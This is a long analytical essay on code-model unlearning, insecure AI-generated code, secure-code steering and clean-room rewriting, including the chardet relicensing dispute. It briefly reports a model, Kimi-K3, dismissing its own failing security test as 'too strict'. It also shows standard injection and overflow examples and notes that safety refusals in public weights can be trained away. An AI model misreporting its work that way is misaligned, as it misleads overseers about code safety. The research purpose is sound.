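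Researchers normally test the model on the same problems before and after unlearning, which makes the comparison much more sensitive. Most problems are easy or hard for both models, so only those that one model solves and the other doesn't help measure the change. Suppose a model loses eight problems and gains none, a fall of 4.9 points. If unlearning had no real effect, each changed problem would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of all eight going the same way would be 1 in 128. This is good evidence of damage, although the fall is well inside the margin of error for a single score. By the same reasoning, losing six problems and gaining none would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but losing five would not.

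To use this method, a reader needs to know how many problems changed in each direction, and papers usually give only totals. UNBIND reduced Qwen's total on MBPP+ from 225 to 219 of 378 problems on CodeSearchNet. If b is the number lost and c the number gained, the margin for the change is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the model lost nine problems and gained three, its score would fall by 1.6 points with a margin of error of 1.8, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 3.4 points to a tiny gain. If it lost 36 and gained 30, the net fall would be the same, but the margin would be 4.2 points. "At most six fewer problems" is a fair description of the result, but it doesn't rule out a loss that programmers would notice.

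HumanEval scores fell for all four models in the deprecated-function study by Tran and colleagues, which makes chance a less likely explanation than if only one model had been tested. However, the four results aren't independent, because all the models attempted the same problems.

### Abilities the benchmarks leave out

A larger set of similar problems would reduce the margin of error but would still test the same narrow range of skills. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short, self-contained Python functions. They don't test whether it can navigate a large repository, use an uncommon library correctly, work out why a program fails, or complete long agent tasks in which it edits files, runs tests and acts on the results over many steps.

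Small losses can add up over such a task. Suppose an agent must get 50 steps right and can't repair its mistakes. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes 61% of the time, and at 98%, it finishes 36% of the time. A one-point loss could easily go undetected on HumanEval. Real agents notice and correct many of their errors, so the effect would usually be smaller, but unlearning might also weaken this ability.

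The code-unlearning studies provide almost no evidence on whether models can still repair repositories or complete long agent tasks. Jiang et al., Chu et al., Tran et al. and Shan et al. all relied on HumanEval, MBPP or extended versions of them, and none reported testing either ability.

Shan and colleagues also made Qwen forget Java and JavaScript code. With FLAT, the model kept 84% of its utility after forgetting Python, but only 6% after forgetting Java and 7% after forgetting JavaScript. UNBIND kept at least 98% in all three cases. However, the two programming benchmarks in the utility score used only Python problems, so they would not have detected damage limited to the model's Java. Only the measures based on predicting and continuing retained code could have shown it.

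Research on ordinary language shows that a narrow test can miss damage caused by unlearning. After unlearning, Fan and colleagues' two Qwen models scored similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 72% for NPO and 76% for RMU. But on maths problems that required a written answer, the RMU model scored 90% and the NPO model scored zero. In another example, an NPO model chose a wrong multiple-choice option, which counted as successful forgetting. When asked to write its answer, it repeated a meaningless fragment.

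### Whether memory can be separated from skill

Uncommon libraries deserve particular attention because forgetting may do the most harm there. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) argues that a model sometimes has to memorize single examples to reach the highest possible accuracy. Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare cases, some of which appear only once in training. The model can't tell whether such an example is a mistake or the only instance of a real category. If it ignores all of them, it will get similar cases wrong. Each case is rare, but together they can matter. For example, if a million obscure library functions are each relevant to one request in ten million, they account for a tenth of all requests.

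A model has to remember the name of an obscure function's third parameter or read the documentation, because it can't deduce the name from general skill. Feldman's argument implies that the harm from forgetting a detail depends on whether future users will need it. The argument doesn't show that a model needs the delivery company's prices, which would help with almost nobody else's work. A general benchmark is a poor way to find out whether future users will need a particular detail.

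Chu and colleagues have some evidence that the kind of memorized sample a model forgets affects how much ability remains. When they made CodeParrot forget access keys, its HumanEval score rose slightly, which they attribute to keys being unusual strings that interfere with the model. Forgetting samples that appeared very often or fairly rarely in the training data also did less harm than forgetting those in between. These patterns are plausible but need confirmation on a stronger model, because CodeParrot solves only about 4% of HumanEval, or seven problems.

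In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues tried to separate memory from reasoning using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. Changes in a direction that supports a general skill affect the loss on many texts, so its average curvature is high, while changes in a direction that supports one memorized passage have little effect on other texts, so its average curvature is low. The researchers removed the lowest-curvature components from several weight matrices of an OLMo model with 7 billion weights. Recitation of memorized passages fell from nearly 100% to about 3%, while performance on logical reasoning stayed close to its original level.

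The edit also damaged other abilities. Arithmetic fell to about two-thirds of its original level, and the model became worse at recalling facts, although it could still find them in text supplied with the question. This suggests that a code model might forget obscure library functions but still use them correctly when the documentation is in the prompt. An experiment on code would have to test whether that holds, and whether the damage to arithmetic carries over to programming.

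RepSelect applies a related idea to chosen data. Sondej and colleagues found that the strongest patterns in a model's response to the forget set were mostly shared with harmless text. In the biology data, these patterns corresponded to words such as "virus" and even "the", and the weaker ones to specific facts. The 50 strongest accounted for 36% of the variation in the model's response to the retain set. Ordinary unlearning methods concentrated their edits on these shared patterns, and so did the training that reversed the edits. This could explain why such methods damage general ability and why the forgetting doesn't last. RepSelect suppresses the shared patterns before it edits the weights, and accuracy on MMLU stayed within 1% to 2% of the original. The five datasets included cybersecurity facts but did not test code writing.

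Developers can also plan for removal before training begins. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), Gaurav Ghosal, Pratyush Maini and Aditi Raghunathan divide some of a model's internal units into a shared group and a group reserved for memorization. Whenever a document appears in training, its identifier switches on the same small set of reserved units. Details specific to that document tend to collect there, while patterns common to many documents collect in the shared units. After training, the developer switches off the reserved units. In tests on models with around a billion weights, the researchers found that the method isolated repeated text while preserving general language ability.

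The method depends on recognizing when a document is repeated. If the fee function appeared in two files with different identifiers, only the shared units would be active for both, and training could store the prices there as if they were general knowledge. Code with dozens of rewritten versions would be the hardest to isolate, and it is also the code models are most likely to reproduce in new words.

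## Vulnerable code and insecure habits

When a model writes code that inserts a customer's name directly into a database query, it may be reproducing a particular vulnerable file or following a habit learned from thousands of them. Making the model forget that file would do little to change the habit.

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 files that build a query from user input, and 3,000 of them join strings. A model that matched these proportions would write the unsafe version 30% of the time. If the developer deletes one of the 3,000, perhaps because it has a CVE number, the share falls to 29.993%. A reference model trained without that file would write unsafe queries almost as often, so by the reference-model standard there is almost nothing to forget. Deleting all 3,000 would have more effect, but the developer would first have to recognize the flaw in every wording:

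```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '%s'" % name
query = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '{name}'"
query = "".join(["SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '", name, "'"])
```

All three lines produce the same command as the original, and a search for `+ name +` would find none of them.

### How often models write insecure code

Hammond Pearce and colleagues ran an early test of GitHub Copilot in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They gave it 89 programming scenarios covering 18 CWE types, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. Because the scenarios were all relevant to security, this figure doesn't estimate how often Copilot's code was vulnerable in general. Copilot has also changed a great deal since.

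Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, wrote 500 prompts for security-sensitive tasks and gave them to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their tool, COBALT, searches the code for suspicious patterns. Where it can, it then uses Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic conditions, to find an input that triggers the flaw. A typical case is this line of C, which reserves memory for n whole numbers of four bytes each:

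```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2³². If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the program needs 2³² + 4 bytes but reserves only 4. It then writes more than a billion numbers past the end of that memory. A safe program checks n before reserving the memory.

COBALT flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate was 87% for integer arithmetic, 56% for input handling, which includes SQL injection, and 25% for cryptography. Z3 found solutions for 1,055 flaws, in at most 54% of the flagged programs. "Proven exploitable" is too strong a term for many of these flaws, though Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company behind COBALT, use it for all of them. Z3 treated n as unlimited even if the rest of a real program would restrict it. On a 64-bit computer, the multiplication above wouldn't overflow for any positive `int`. The 55.8% is closer to the share of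 programs without a recommended safeguard than to the share an attacker could break into.

The study also left out the most capable models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) tested the strongest models of October 2026 on CWEval and BaxBench, two benchmarks where a program must be both correct and secure to pass.

| Models | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier models | 72.8% to 74.9% | 56.2% to 58.5% |
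| Open-weight frontier models | 56.7% to 69.4% | 40.4% to 52.5% |
| Open models from the main experiments | 45.0% to 49.5% | 26.4% to 33.0% |

Across 13 models, these scores correlated strongly with scores on a test of competitive programming (0.95 and 0.97). Models that program better therefore tend to write safer code without any special treatment. But on a third benchmark, SusVibes, every frontier model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) followed families of models over time and found that this gap can persist as models improve at both functionality and security. For instance, the gap wasn't significantly narrower for Google's newest models when they had one attempt per task.

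### Recall or habit

If models mostly copied flaws from examples, showing them a vulnerable function should make their code worse. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested this with 200 real vulnerable functions, covering 75 CWE types, and their repaired versions. They showed six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, either the vulnerable or the repaired version of a function, with otherwise identical instructions, and checked the code the models wrote.

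A single vulnerable example raised the rate of flawed output by only 1.0% to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant, and a good example didn't help either. The models' baseline rate of flawed code was about 45%. Wu and colleagues attribute the flaws to entrenched behaviour.

Across the six models, only the vulnerable example led to a flaw in 287 cases, and only the repaired one did in about 187. If each case is one function tested on one model, chance would rarely produce so uneven a split, so the choice of example probably has a modest effect, although Wu and colleagues describe the results as symmetrical. They also appear to have used a prompted language model to identify the flaws, and in a separate experiment they found such models unreliable at this. Errors in identifying flaws would make the two groups look more alike.

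The experiment also cannot fully separate habit from recall, because the functions are public and a model given only the repaired version might still have recalled the vulnerable one from training.

An audit in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) comes closest to testing whether models recall specific vulnerable code. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models to find the cause. Claude Fable 5 had the most verbatim copies of code from the original project, and copied the vulnerability too. GPT-5.6-Sol also often reproduced the original code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote its own code but left out basic defences. Kimi-K3 implemented little beyond what the task spelled out, and when its own tests revealed a security problem, it wrote that the test was too strict.

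Current models therefore show both recall and habit, in proportions that vary by model. The audit covers only failures, and only 20 per model, so it doesn't show how often either happens in normal use. Forgetting particular files might have prevented some of Claude Fable 5's failures but would not have prevented any of Kimi-K3's.

Habit would also explain why instructions sometimes help so little. When Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow security best practice and guard against integer overflow, the number of flagged programs fell from 162 of 250 (64.8%) to 152 (60.8%). The results for memory allocation hardly changed. Blain and Noiseux suggest that most C code on the internet omits the overflow check, so models have learned code without it as the norm.

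Security instructions work much better against other flaws. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), commercial models given a general request for secure code had an average safe-code rate of 84.3%. Naming the specific weakness to avoid in each task raised it to 95.4%. The two studies used different models, tasks and detectors, so the contrast proves little by itself. But it fits the idea that a model can follow a security instruction more easily when it has often seen the safe version and can tell where it applies.

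Many models seem to have already dropped the habit of writing unsafe SQL queries. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) compared 411 programs by nine open-weight models with 117 answers from Stack Overflow. Simple text patterns found user input joined into an SQL command in about 12% of the relevant human answers, but in none of the model programs. The human figure is based on at most 16 answers. Still, the models wrote safe queries even though they had presumably trained on many unsafe ones.

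The model programs did worse on passwords and keys. Where Rashidi checked for a secret written directly into the code, 36% of the model programs had one and none of the human answers did. His explanation is that a model asked for a complete program fills in every value, often with a placeholder such as `your-secret-key`, while a human answer leaves that line to the reader. If so, the flaw comes partly from the request, and deleting training files would not remove it.

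### A rewritten flaw is still a flaw

Rewriting code may settle a copyright problem, but it can leave a security flaw as dangerous as before. The table compares the original unsafe query with three other versions.

| Customer name | Joined string | Rewritten as an f-string | Quotation marks deleted from the name | Prepared statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Ada` | Her orders | Her orders | Her orders | Her orders |
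| `O'Brien` | Error | Error | No orders | His orders |
| `' OR '1'='1` | Everybody's orders | Everybody's orders | No orders | No orders |

The f-string version is functionally equivalent to the original, while a repair has to return the same result as the original for Ada and a different one for the attack. It also has to return a different result for O'Brien, an ordinary name whose apostrophe breaks the original query. Repairs therefore have to be tested against what the program should do. A tester who used the flawed program's output as the standard would mark the prepared statement wrong for finding O'Brien's orders.

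Deleting the quotation marks stops this attack but loses O'Brien's orders, so a security test alone would not detect the damage. Separate averages for security and function can also fail to show it. If 80 of 100 programs work and 80 are secure, anywhere from 60 to 80 could both work and be secure.

In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) applied DeepGuard, an existing security method, to the code model StarCoder2-3B. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 68.5% to 99.2%, but the share of all programs that worked fell from 89.4% to 60.0%. As a result, the share of all programs that both worked and were secure fell slightly, from 61.2% to 59.5%.

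The same trade-off appears in hardware design. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Verilog, a language for describing chips. Without a security instruction, 76.3% of its designs worked, 15.7% were secure and 8.2% were both. When the prompt named the weakness to avoid, the secure share rose to 64.7% and the share that were both rose nearly sixfold to 46.9%, but the working share fell to 56.9%.

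### Training on secure examples

A developer can train a model to prefer safer code instead of trying to erase insecure code. Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with three kinds of prompt in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*. They used ten scenarios, four programming languages and five models, and checked 9,600 programs with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for known types of flaw. The table gives the range of average reductions in flaws across models, weighted by severity.

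| Method | Reduction in total severity |
|---|---|
| Showing the model its insecure code and telling it to avoid this | 9% to 34% |
| A list of security rules | 40% to 50% |
| A security prompt written by the model itself | 53% to 69% |
| Fine-tuning on secure code | 76% to 83% |

Fine-tuning removed every SQL injection that CodeQL had found in four of the models' code. The researchers could not fine-tune the fifth model, GPT-5. Fine-tuning was less effective at fixing input validation, where the right check depends on what the program is for. Some repairs introduced new weaknesses, often through the validation code that a model had added.

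The fine-tuning experiment doesn't show whether the models learned general habits that would make their code safer in unfamiliar programs. For each language, Jahromi and colleagues trained the models on 54 secure examples, including several correct completions of the same ten scenarios they later used as the test. A model could do well by learning those answers.

Security prompts also affected whether the code worked. GPT-5 passed 96.7% of the functional tests in JavaScript before any intervention and 76.7% after seeing insecure examples. In Python, the list of security rules reduced its pass rate from 96.3% to 83.3%. But the same list raised GPT-4.1's pass rate in Java from 93.3% to 96.3%.

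Later training unrelated to code can also weaken secure coding habits. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on online comments. Flaws in the models' code then rose by a relative 16% with harmless comments and 34% with toxic ones, though the code still passed its functional tests. One of the two checkers they used, Pylint, mostly looks for general programming mistakes, so some of the increase may have little to do with security.

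### Steering by internal signals of vulnerability

A model's hidden states can contain information about vulnerabilities that is missing from its answers. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a description of a weakness and some examples, then asked it whether pieces of code were vulnerable. The model was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. They also trained linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to separate vulnerable from secure code. With only about 50 to 150 training examples per weakness, the probes were right 79% of the time.

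Yu and colleagues used the probes to steer the model as it wrote. For each of nine CWE types, they calculated a correction, Δ, that points from vulnerable towards secure code. The simplest version subtracts the average hidden state for vulnerable examples from the average for secure ones. At each token, the rule is

new state = old state + α(t) × Δ, if the probe detects that weakness

and otherwise the state stays as it is. The factor α(t) shrinks as the number of generated tokens, t, grows, so that the corrections don't accumulate.

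The design resembles UNBIND, which also has a detector and a change of direction. But UNBIND pushes the model away from particular text, whereas these corrections push it towards secure programming in general, so a probe could respond to a flaw even when the wording is new.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs that CodeQL found secure | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Correction calculated by a small neural network | 85.7% | 81.2% |
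| Correction taken from the probe | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| The same, applied at every token | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| The same, without shrinking | 85.8% | 69.6% |

The paper's headline gains, 8.9 points in security and 2.1 in HumanEval, come from two different versions of the method. Both versions improved both scores, but HumanEval is a separate test and doesn't show whether the programs in the security test worked, so some of them could have been secure but broken. The larger Qwen2.5-Coder-14B started at 87.8% and never got above 88.5%.

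Yu and colleagues also reversed the corrections to make the code less secure. This lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of secure code only slightly, from 76.8% to 75.5% at most, but anyone who can steer a model's hidden states can try to do the same.

### Task vectors

A task vector, the change in weights from training on chosen data, can be added as well as subtracted. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on secure code and another on vulnerable code, using 803 pairs of programs that did the same job. They then combined the two changes:

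new weights = original weights + secure change − 1.5 × vulnerable change

With ordinary fine-tuning, the subtraction works poorly. Suppose a weight starts at 0.40, training on secure code moves it to 0.45, and training on vulnerable code moves it to 0.44. The formula gives 0.40 + 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.39, which cancels everything the model learned from the secure code. This happens because both copies mostly learned the same thing, how to write that kind of program. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.58, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite direction.

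Wang and colleagues therefore used a training method that focuses on the tokens where the paired programs differ, such as those that turn a joined string into a prepared statement. The similarity fell to −0.52. If training on vulnerable code now moves the weight to 0.36, the formula gives 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.51, and the two changes reinforce each other. Gradient ascent on whole vulnerable files has the same problem as the first version.

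The table gives the share of attempts that passed, before and after, for five of the six models tested.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 88.8% → 91.5% | 66.5% → 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.2% → 97.2% | 60.0% → 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 82.9% → 80.9% | 57.6% → 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 87.8% → 84.2% | 66.1% → 68.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 89.4% → 89.2% | 61.2% → 74.8% |

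These are the most useful results of the three approaches, because each program had to pass both tests. But they come from only 17 scenarios, so each scenario is worth almost six points. Wang and colleagues also chose the multiplier of 1.5 by comparing results on those same scenarios, which probably makes the method look better than it is. At high multipliers, the models began to write code that didn't work.

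Another test used 12 scenarios with weaknesses that did not appear in the extra training pairs. The joint score rose for all six models, by 2.0 to 39.1 points, which is better evidence of a changed habit than the main result.

Comparisons with rival methods are less reliable. Yu and colleagues found that an older method, SVEN, reduced Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's security rate from 76.8% to 65.0%, while Wang and colleagues found that it raised the rate from 77.1% to 80.8%. The set-up evidently matters a good deal. In all these studies, code counts as secure if CodeQL raises no relevant alarm. But CodeQL found none of the 90 flaws that Blain and Noiseux had confirmed with Z3 in their smaller experiment, so code could pass and still lack an overflow check.

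### The case against erasing knowledge of flaws

All three approaches use examples of good code, and two also need examples of bad code. Erasing the bad code from the model is a different strategy that could leave the model unable to find or repair flaws in other people's programs.

Rashidi asked models to fix 21 short programs, each containing one well-known vulnerability. He counted a repair as successful only if it removed the insecure pattern and added the expected secure one. Of 131 repairs, 77% succeeded, and 16% removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one. For example, a model might delete an outdated method of scrambling passwords and then store them as plain text.

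Success depended on the kind of repair. The models fixed 27 of 28 SQL injections, where the vulnerable code has a standard replacement. They fixed only 29% of the Python programs that let a visitor read files outside the intended folder, and none of the three that could redirect a visitor to a hostile website. Those repairs require adding a check, and choosing the right one requires understanding the attack.

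Matching text patterns is a crude test, and some of the 16% may have been valid repairs in a form Rashidi hadn't anticipated. Still, the failure is what one would expect from a model that had only learned to avoid a bad pattern. Tran and colleagues' models similarly dropped outdated library functions far more often than they adopted the replacements. Jiang and colleagues' PROD experiment on insecure code didn't measure whether the model could still repair a vulnerability.

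The SQL results also suggest that erasure is often unnecessary, because a model can know a flaw without habitually writing it. Rashidi's models almost always recognized and repaired an unsafe query, but they didn't write one when asked for a new program.

Models can also use what they know about flaws to avoid them. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, asked models to predict which weaknesses might arise in a task before writing the code. This reduced the targeted flaws by only 1.9% on average but by 12.4% with GPT-4o. These warnings worked best when they named the weakness and explained how it could arise in that program. Some smaller models wrote poor warnings and did slightly worse as a result.

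When Blain and Noiseux returned 89 flawed programs to the models that had written them, the models identified 70 as vulnerable. Six conventional tools together had found only two of the 90 flaws in that set. The comparison is unfair to the tools because the models reviewed only flawed programs. Mistral Large scored 100%, but so would a model that called every program vulnerable. Some models have this bias. In the prompting test by Yu and colleagues, CodeLlama-7B correctly classified 64% of the vulnerable programs but only 10% of the secure ones.

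There is also a serious argument for keeping knowledge of vulnerabilities out of a model. A model that can find a missing check in its user's program can also find one in somebody else's, and the user may be an attacker. Even an unreliable model may help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find them all. Refusals and monitoring work only while the developer controls the model. Once the weights are public, a user can train the refusals away, but knowledge the model never had is much harder to add.

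This argument is strongest for public weights and for specialized knowledge that few honest programmers need, such as a working attack on a particular product. It is much weaker for common flaws. The documentation for prepared statements explains SQL injection, and a model without knowledge of the attack would be less likely to write the safe version. Its users would publish more vulnerable programs, and attackers could find the flaws with another model. Erasing examples of flaws, like removing malware from the training data, would also leave intact the general ability to read code and notice mistakes.

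Restricting what a hosted model will do avoids some of these losses, but it also hinders honest users. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Anthropic's safety system rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts to write secure code.

A direct test of erasure would give a model equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired programs, before and after unlearning, and measure how many flaws it finds, how many false alarms it raises, and whether its repairs still work. Both versions could then attempt to write attacks, which would show whether unlearning had reduced the model's usefulness to attackers more than to defenders.

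## Clean-room engineering and code written by AI

Long before code models existed, programmers used clean-room engineering to rebuild software without copying it. One team studies a program and describes what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the description. The goal is functional equivalence, which means that the new program does the same job as the old one. A code model can now do much of this work in hours, but it may have been trained on the program it is replacing.

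### How a clean room works

Suppose a competitor wants its own version of the delivery company's fee function. A typical procedure has four parts:

1. The first team reads and runs the original code and writes a specification of its behaviour.
2. A reviewer, often a lawyer, deletes anything in the specification that reveals the original's wording or structure.
3. The second team writes the new program from the specification. If it has questions, the reviewer passes them on in writing and checks the answers.
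4. The company keeps the specification, the messages and a record of who could open which files.

For the fee function, the specification would give the charge per kilo, the price for each city and the error for an unknown city. A careless version might add "store the prices in a dictionary called `fees` and the weight charge in `base`". The second team would then reproduce some of the original code's expression without having seen it.

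Even the careful version contains the three prices, because the new function couldn't match the old one without them. A clean room therefore helps against a copyright claim but doesn't keep a price list secret. It also doesn't help against a patent, which can cover a method even if someone else invents it independently.

The best-known clean-room projects reproduced the behaviour of the BIOS in IBM's first personal computer. The BIOS is built-in software that starts the computer and lets other programs use the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM printed its source code in a technical manual, so competitors could read it, but copying it would have infringed IBM's copyright. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that Compaq had one team reverse engineer the BIOS in 1982 and another write a new version from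 the resulting specification. Phoenix Technologies later built its own version in a similar way and sold it to other manufacturers. Both versions had to behave almost exactly like IBM's, because a clone that handled even a few BIOS requests differently could fail to run existing programs.

### Access, similarity and filtering

A copyright owner who sues for infringement must show that the defendant copied the work. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so US courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the original and the similarity between the two works. The owner must also show that the similarity is substantial and concerns expression that copyright protects. Someone who creates a work independently doesn't infringe, however similar it is to the original. Clean-room records are evidence that the people who wrote the new code had no access to the original.

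*Computer Associates v. Altai*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 1992, involved both a copied program and a clean rewrite. A programmer who moved from Computer Associates to Altai took source code with him and used it for about 30% of one component of an Altai product. After Computer Associates sued, Altai had eight other programmers rewrite the component without his involvement or access to the old code. Altai had to pay about $364,000 in damages for the copied version, but the court held that the rewrite did not infringe copyright. It sent a separate claim about trade secrets back to the lower court.

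The court also set out a method for comparing programs. A judge first breaks the original down into levels, from its overall purpose to its individual lines. At each level, the judge filters out ideas, elements that efficiency or outside constraints dictate, and material from the public domain. Only what remains counts in the comparison. For the fee function, the filtering might go like this:

| Element | Probable treatment |
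|---|---|
| Adding a charge by weight to a charge by city | Filtered out as a method |
| The function's name and its two inputs | Filtered out if other programs have to call it |
| Looking up the city in a dictionary | Filtered out as an ordinary, efficient technique |
| Each single price | Filtered out as a fact |
| The names inside the function and the arrangement of its statements | Left for comparison |

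So little is left that a court might find no infringement even in a close copy. A program of several thousand lines would leave much more, such as how its author divided it into modules when other divisions would have worked just as well.

In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), NEC used a clean room to test whether similarities between its microcode and Intel's came from copying. Microcode is the set of low-level instructions with which a processor carries out each machine instruction. The engineer who wrote NEC's microcode had studied Intel's, so NEC could not rely on a lack of access. For the lawsuit, it had an outside engineer who had never seen Intel's microcode write another version under clean-room conditions. His version resembled Intel's in many of the same places that NEC's did. The court took this as strong evidence that the hardware and the required functions had caused the similarities, and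 it found no infringement.

The outside engineer's code served the same purpose as a reference model, showing how much similarity to expect from someone who had never seen the original. The case also shows that a clean room is strong evidence of independence but not a legal requirement, since NEC won even though its product didn't come from one. Copyright law doesn't forbid a programmer to read a program and then write a competing one, but a programmer who does so will find it harder to prove that none of the original's expression carried over.

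### The chardet dispute

In March 2026, a rewrite of chardet, a small Python library, raised these questions about AI-generated code. Chardet detects which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a weaker form of copyleft. Closed programs may use an LGPL library, but anyone who distributes a modified version of the library must keep it under the LGPL. Pilgrim withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has been responsible for every release since July 2012.

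The licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the modules that come with the language. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes Blanchard as writing in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could, but that chardet was based on code under the LGPL. Five years later, he released version 7.0.0, which Claude had written, under the MIT licence and described it as a ground-up rewrite. It kept the same name and public interface, so existing programs could use it without changes, and according to the release notes it was faster and more accurate.

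Pilgrim reappeared within days to object. He argued that the maintainers had no right to change the licence because they'd had "ample exposure" to the LGPL code, so the rewrite was not a clean-room implementation. He also argued that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

Blanchard agreed that the strict separation of a clean room "did not exist here". But he called the clean room "a means to an end, not the end itself". The end was code that isn't a derivative work, and he said he could show by measurement that he had achieved it. JPlag, the plagiarism detector that Colombo and colleagues used, measured a maximum similarity of 1.29% between version 7.0.0 and the previous release, compared with about 80% to 93% between other releases. Blanchard also said he had started in an empty repository without the old source code and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code.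 He had designed, reviewed and tested the new version, but had not written the code by hand.

Later that month, Willison added a comment by Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current GPL and LGPL. Fontana saw no basis for concluding that version 7.0.0 had to be under the LGPL, because as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected expression from the earlier versions in it. He also said he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker says Fontana's copyright analysis is probably right.

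It fits the older cases too. Pilgrim's objection establishes access, which Blanchard never denied, but NEC's engineer also had access. To win in court, Pilgrim would have to identify protected expression from the original code that remains in the new version.

However, Blanchard's measurement is less decisive than he suggests. Corbet observes that if a model translated chardet into Lisp, the similarity would be very low, yet most people would still call the result a derivative. Chardet's own history supports Corbet's point. According to Willison, Pilgrim wrote the original code by manually translating a Mozilla library from C into Python. The C and Python versions would share few tokens, but Blanchard himself had treated the older library's licence as binding.

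### The maintainer's exposure and the model's

Blanchard and Claude had both encountered the old code, in ways that raise different problems. Blanchard had maintained it for more than a decade. He wrote none of the new code, but he could have carried over the old architecture through his design decisions and reviews. The design documents are public, so anyone can compare them with the old program.

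Claude could have been exposed to the old code during the session or in training. Willison found from the published plan for the rewrite that Claude consulted one file from the old codebase, `metadata/charsets.py`, despite the empty repository. The file lists character sets and their properties. A court might filter out much of the list as fact, though its selection and arrangement could still count as expression.

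Claude had also very likely trained on chardet, as Willison notes, although outsiders can't confirm this. Blanchard's instruction to avoid LGPL code could not remove anything from the weights. Models tend to memorize code like chardet, because many projects contain copies of it and its older versions include long tables of data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that models reproduce such data more often than program logic.

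The important copyright question is whether the new version contains any memorized expression. The JPlag result makes long verbatim passages unlikely. A tester could check further by prompting Claude with the openings of old chardet functions and searching version 7.0.0 for any old code it reproduces.

Meeker suggests that AI can help with clean rooms by acting as a neutral party between the people who specify the program and those who rebuild it. That works only if the model hasn't learned the original. One agent could write a specification from the old code, and a second could build from it in a separate workspace. But if both agents run the same model, they have the same training. A strict clean room would need a second model trained without the original program. The openly licensed Comma models come closest to this for copyleft code, but they are far worse at programming than Claude,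 and some mislabelled copyleft files probably got through their licence filter.

### After the rewrite

Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't even require users to keep a notice. Meeker explains this as an attempt to avoid the question of whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-generated code. The dispute doesn't appear to have reached a court.

Its effect on other projects has been larger. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls it the first high-profile case in which AI-assisted relicensing of copyleft code had become practical. The paper notes that the programs around which copyleft developed, including the Linux kernel and the GCC compiler, would once have taken years of skilled work to rebuild. It argues only that the cost barrier to such rewrites has fallen, and leaves open whether they succeed legally. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening*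 (2026) goes further and announces the end of copyright for all software. That overstates the case, because a rewrite that keeps protected structure can still infringe copyright.

In November 2026, Asahi Linux, a project that brings Linux to Apple's computers, announced a move from the MIT licence to the GPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that the project had spotted "LLM-assisted license laundering". The GPL gives the project stronger terms to enforce against someone who distributes a derivative of its code, but offers no more protection than the MIT licence did against a truly independent rewrite.

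### What a low similarity score can prove

*A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of evidence Blanchard offered. The researchers gave coding agents six copyleft Python projects and asked for rewrites, leaving the original code in each agent's workspace. The agents then repaired their work until it passed a fixed set of behavioural tests or the session ended. The researchers pasted in standard prompts and never edited the code themselves.

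In the first experiment, five agents each rewrote one project under three prompts. Median JPlag similarity was 64% when the agents were told to keep the file layout, 51% when they were told to use a different style of programming, and 22% when they were told to use a new architecture. All 15 rewrites eventually passed the tests, and the first draft took a median of 18 minutes.

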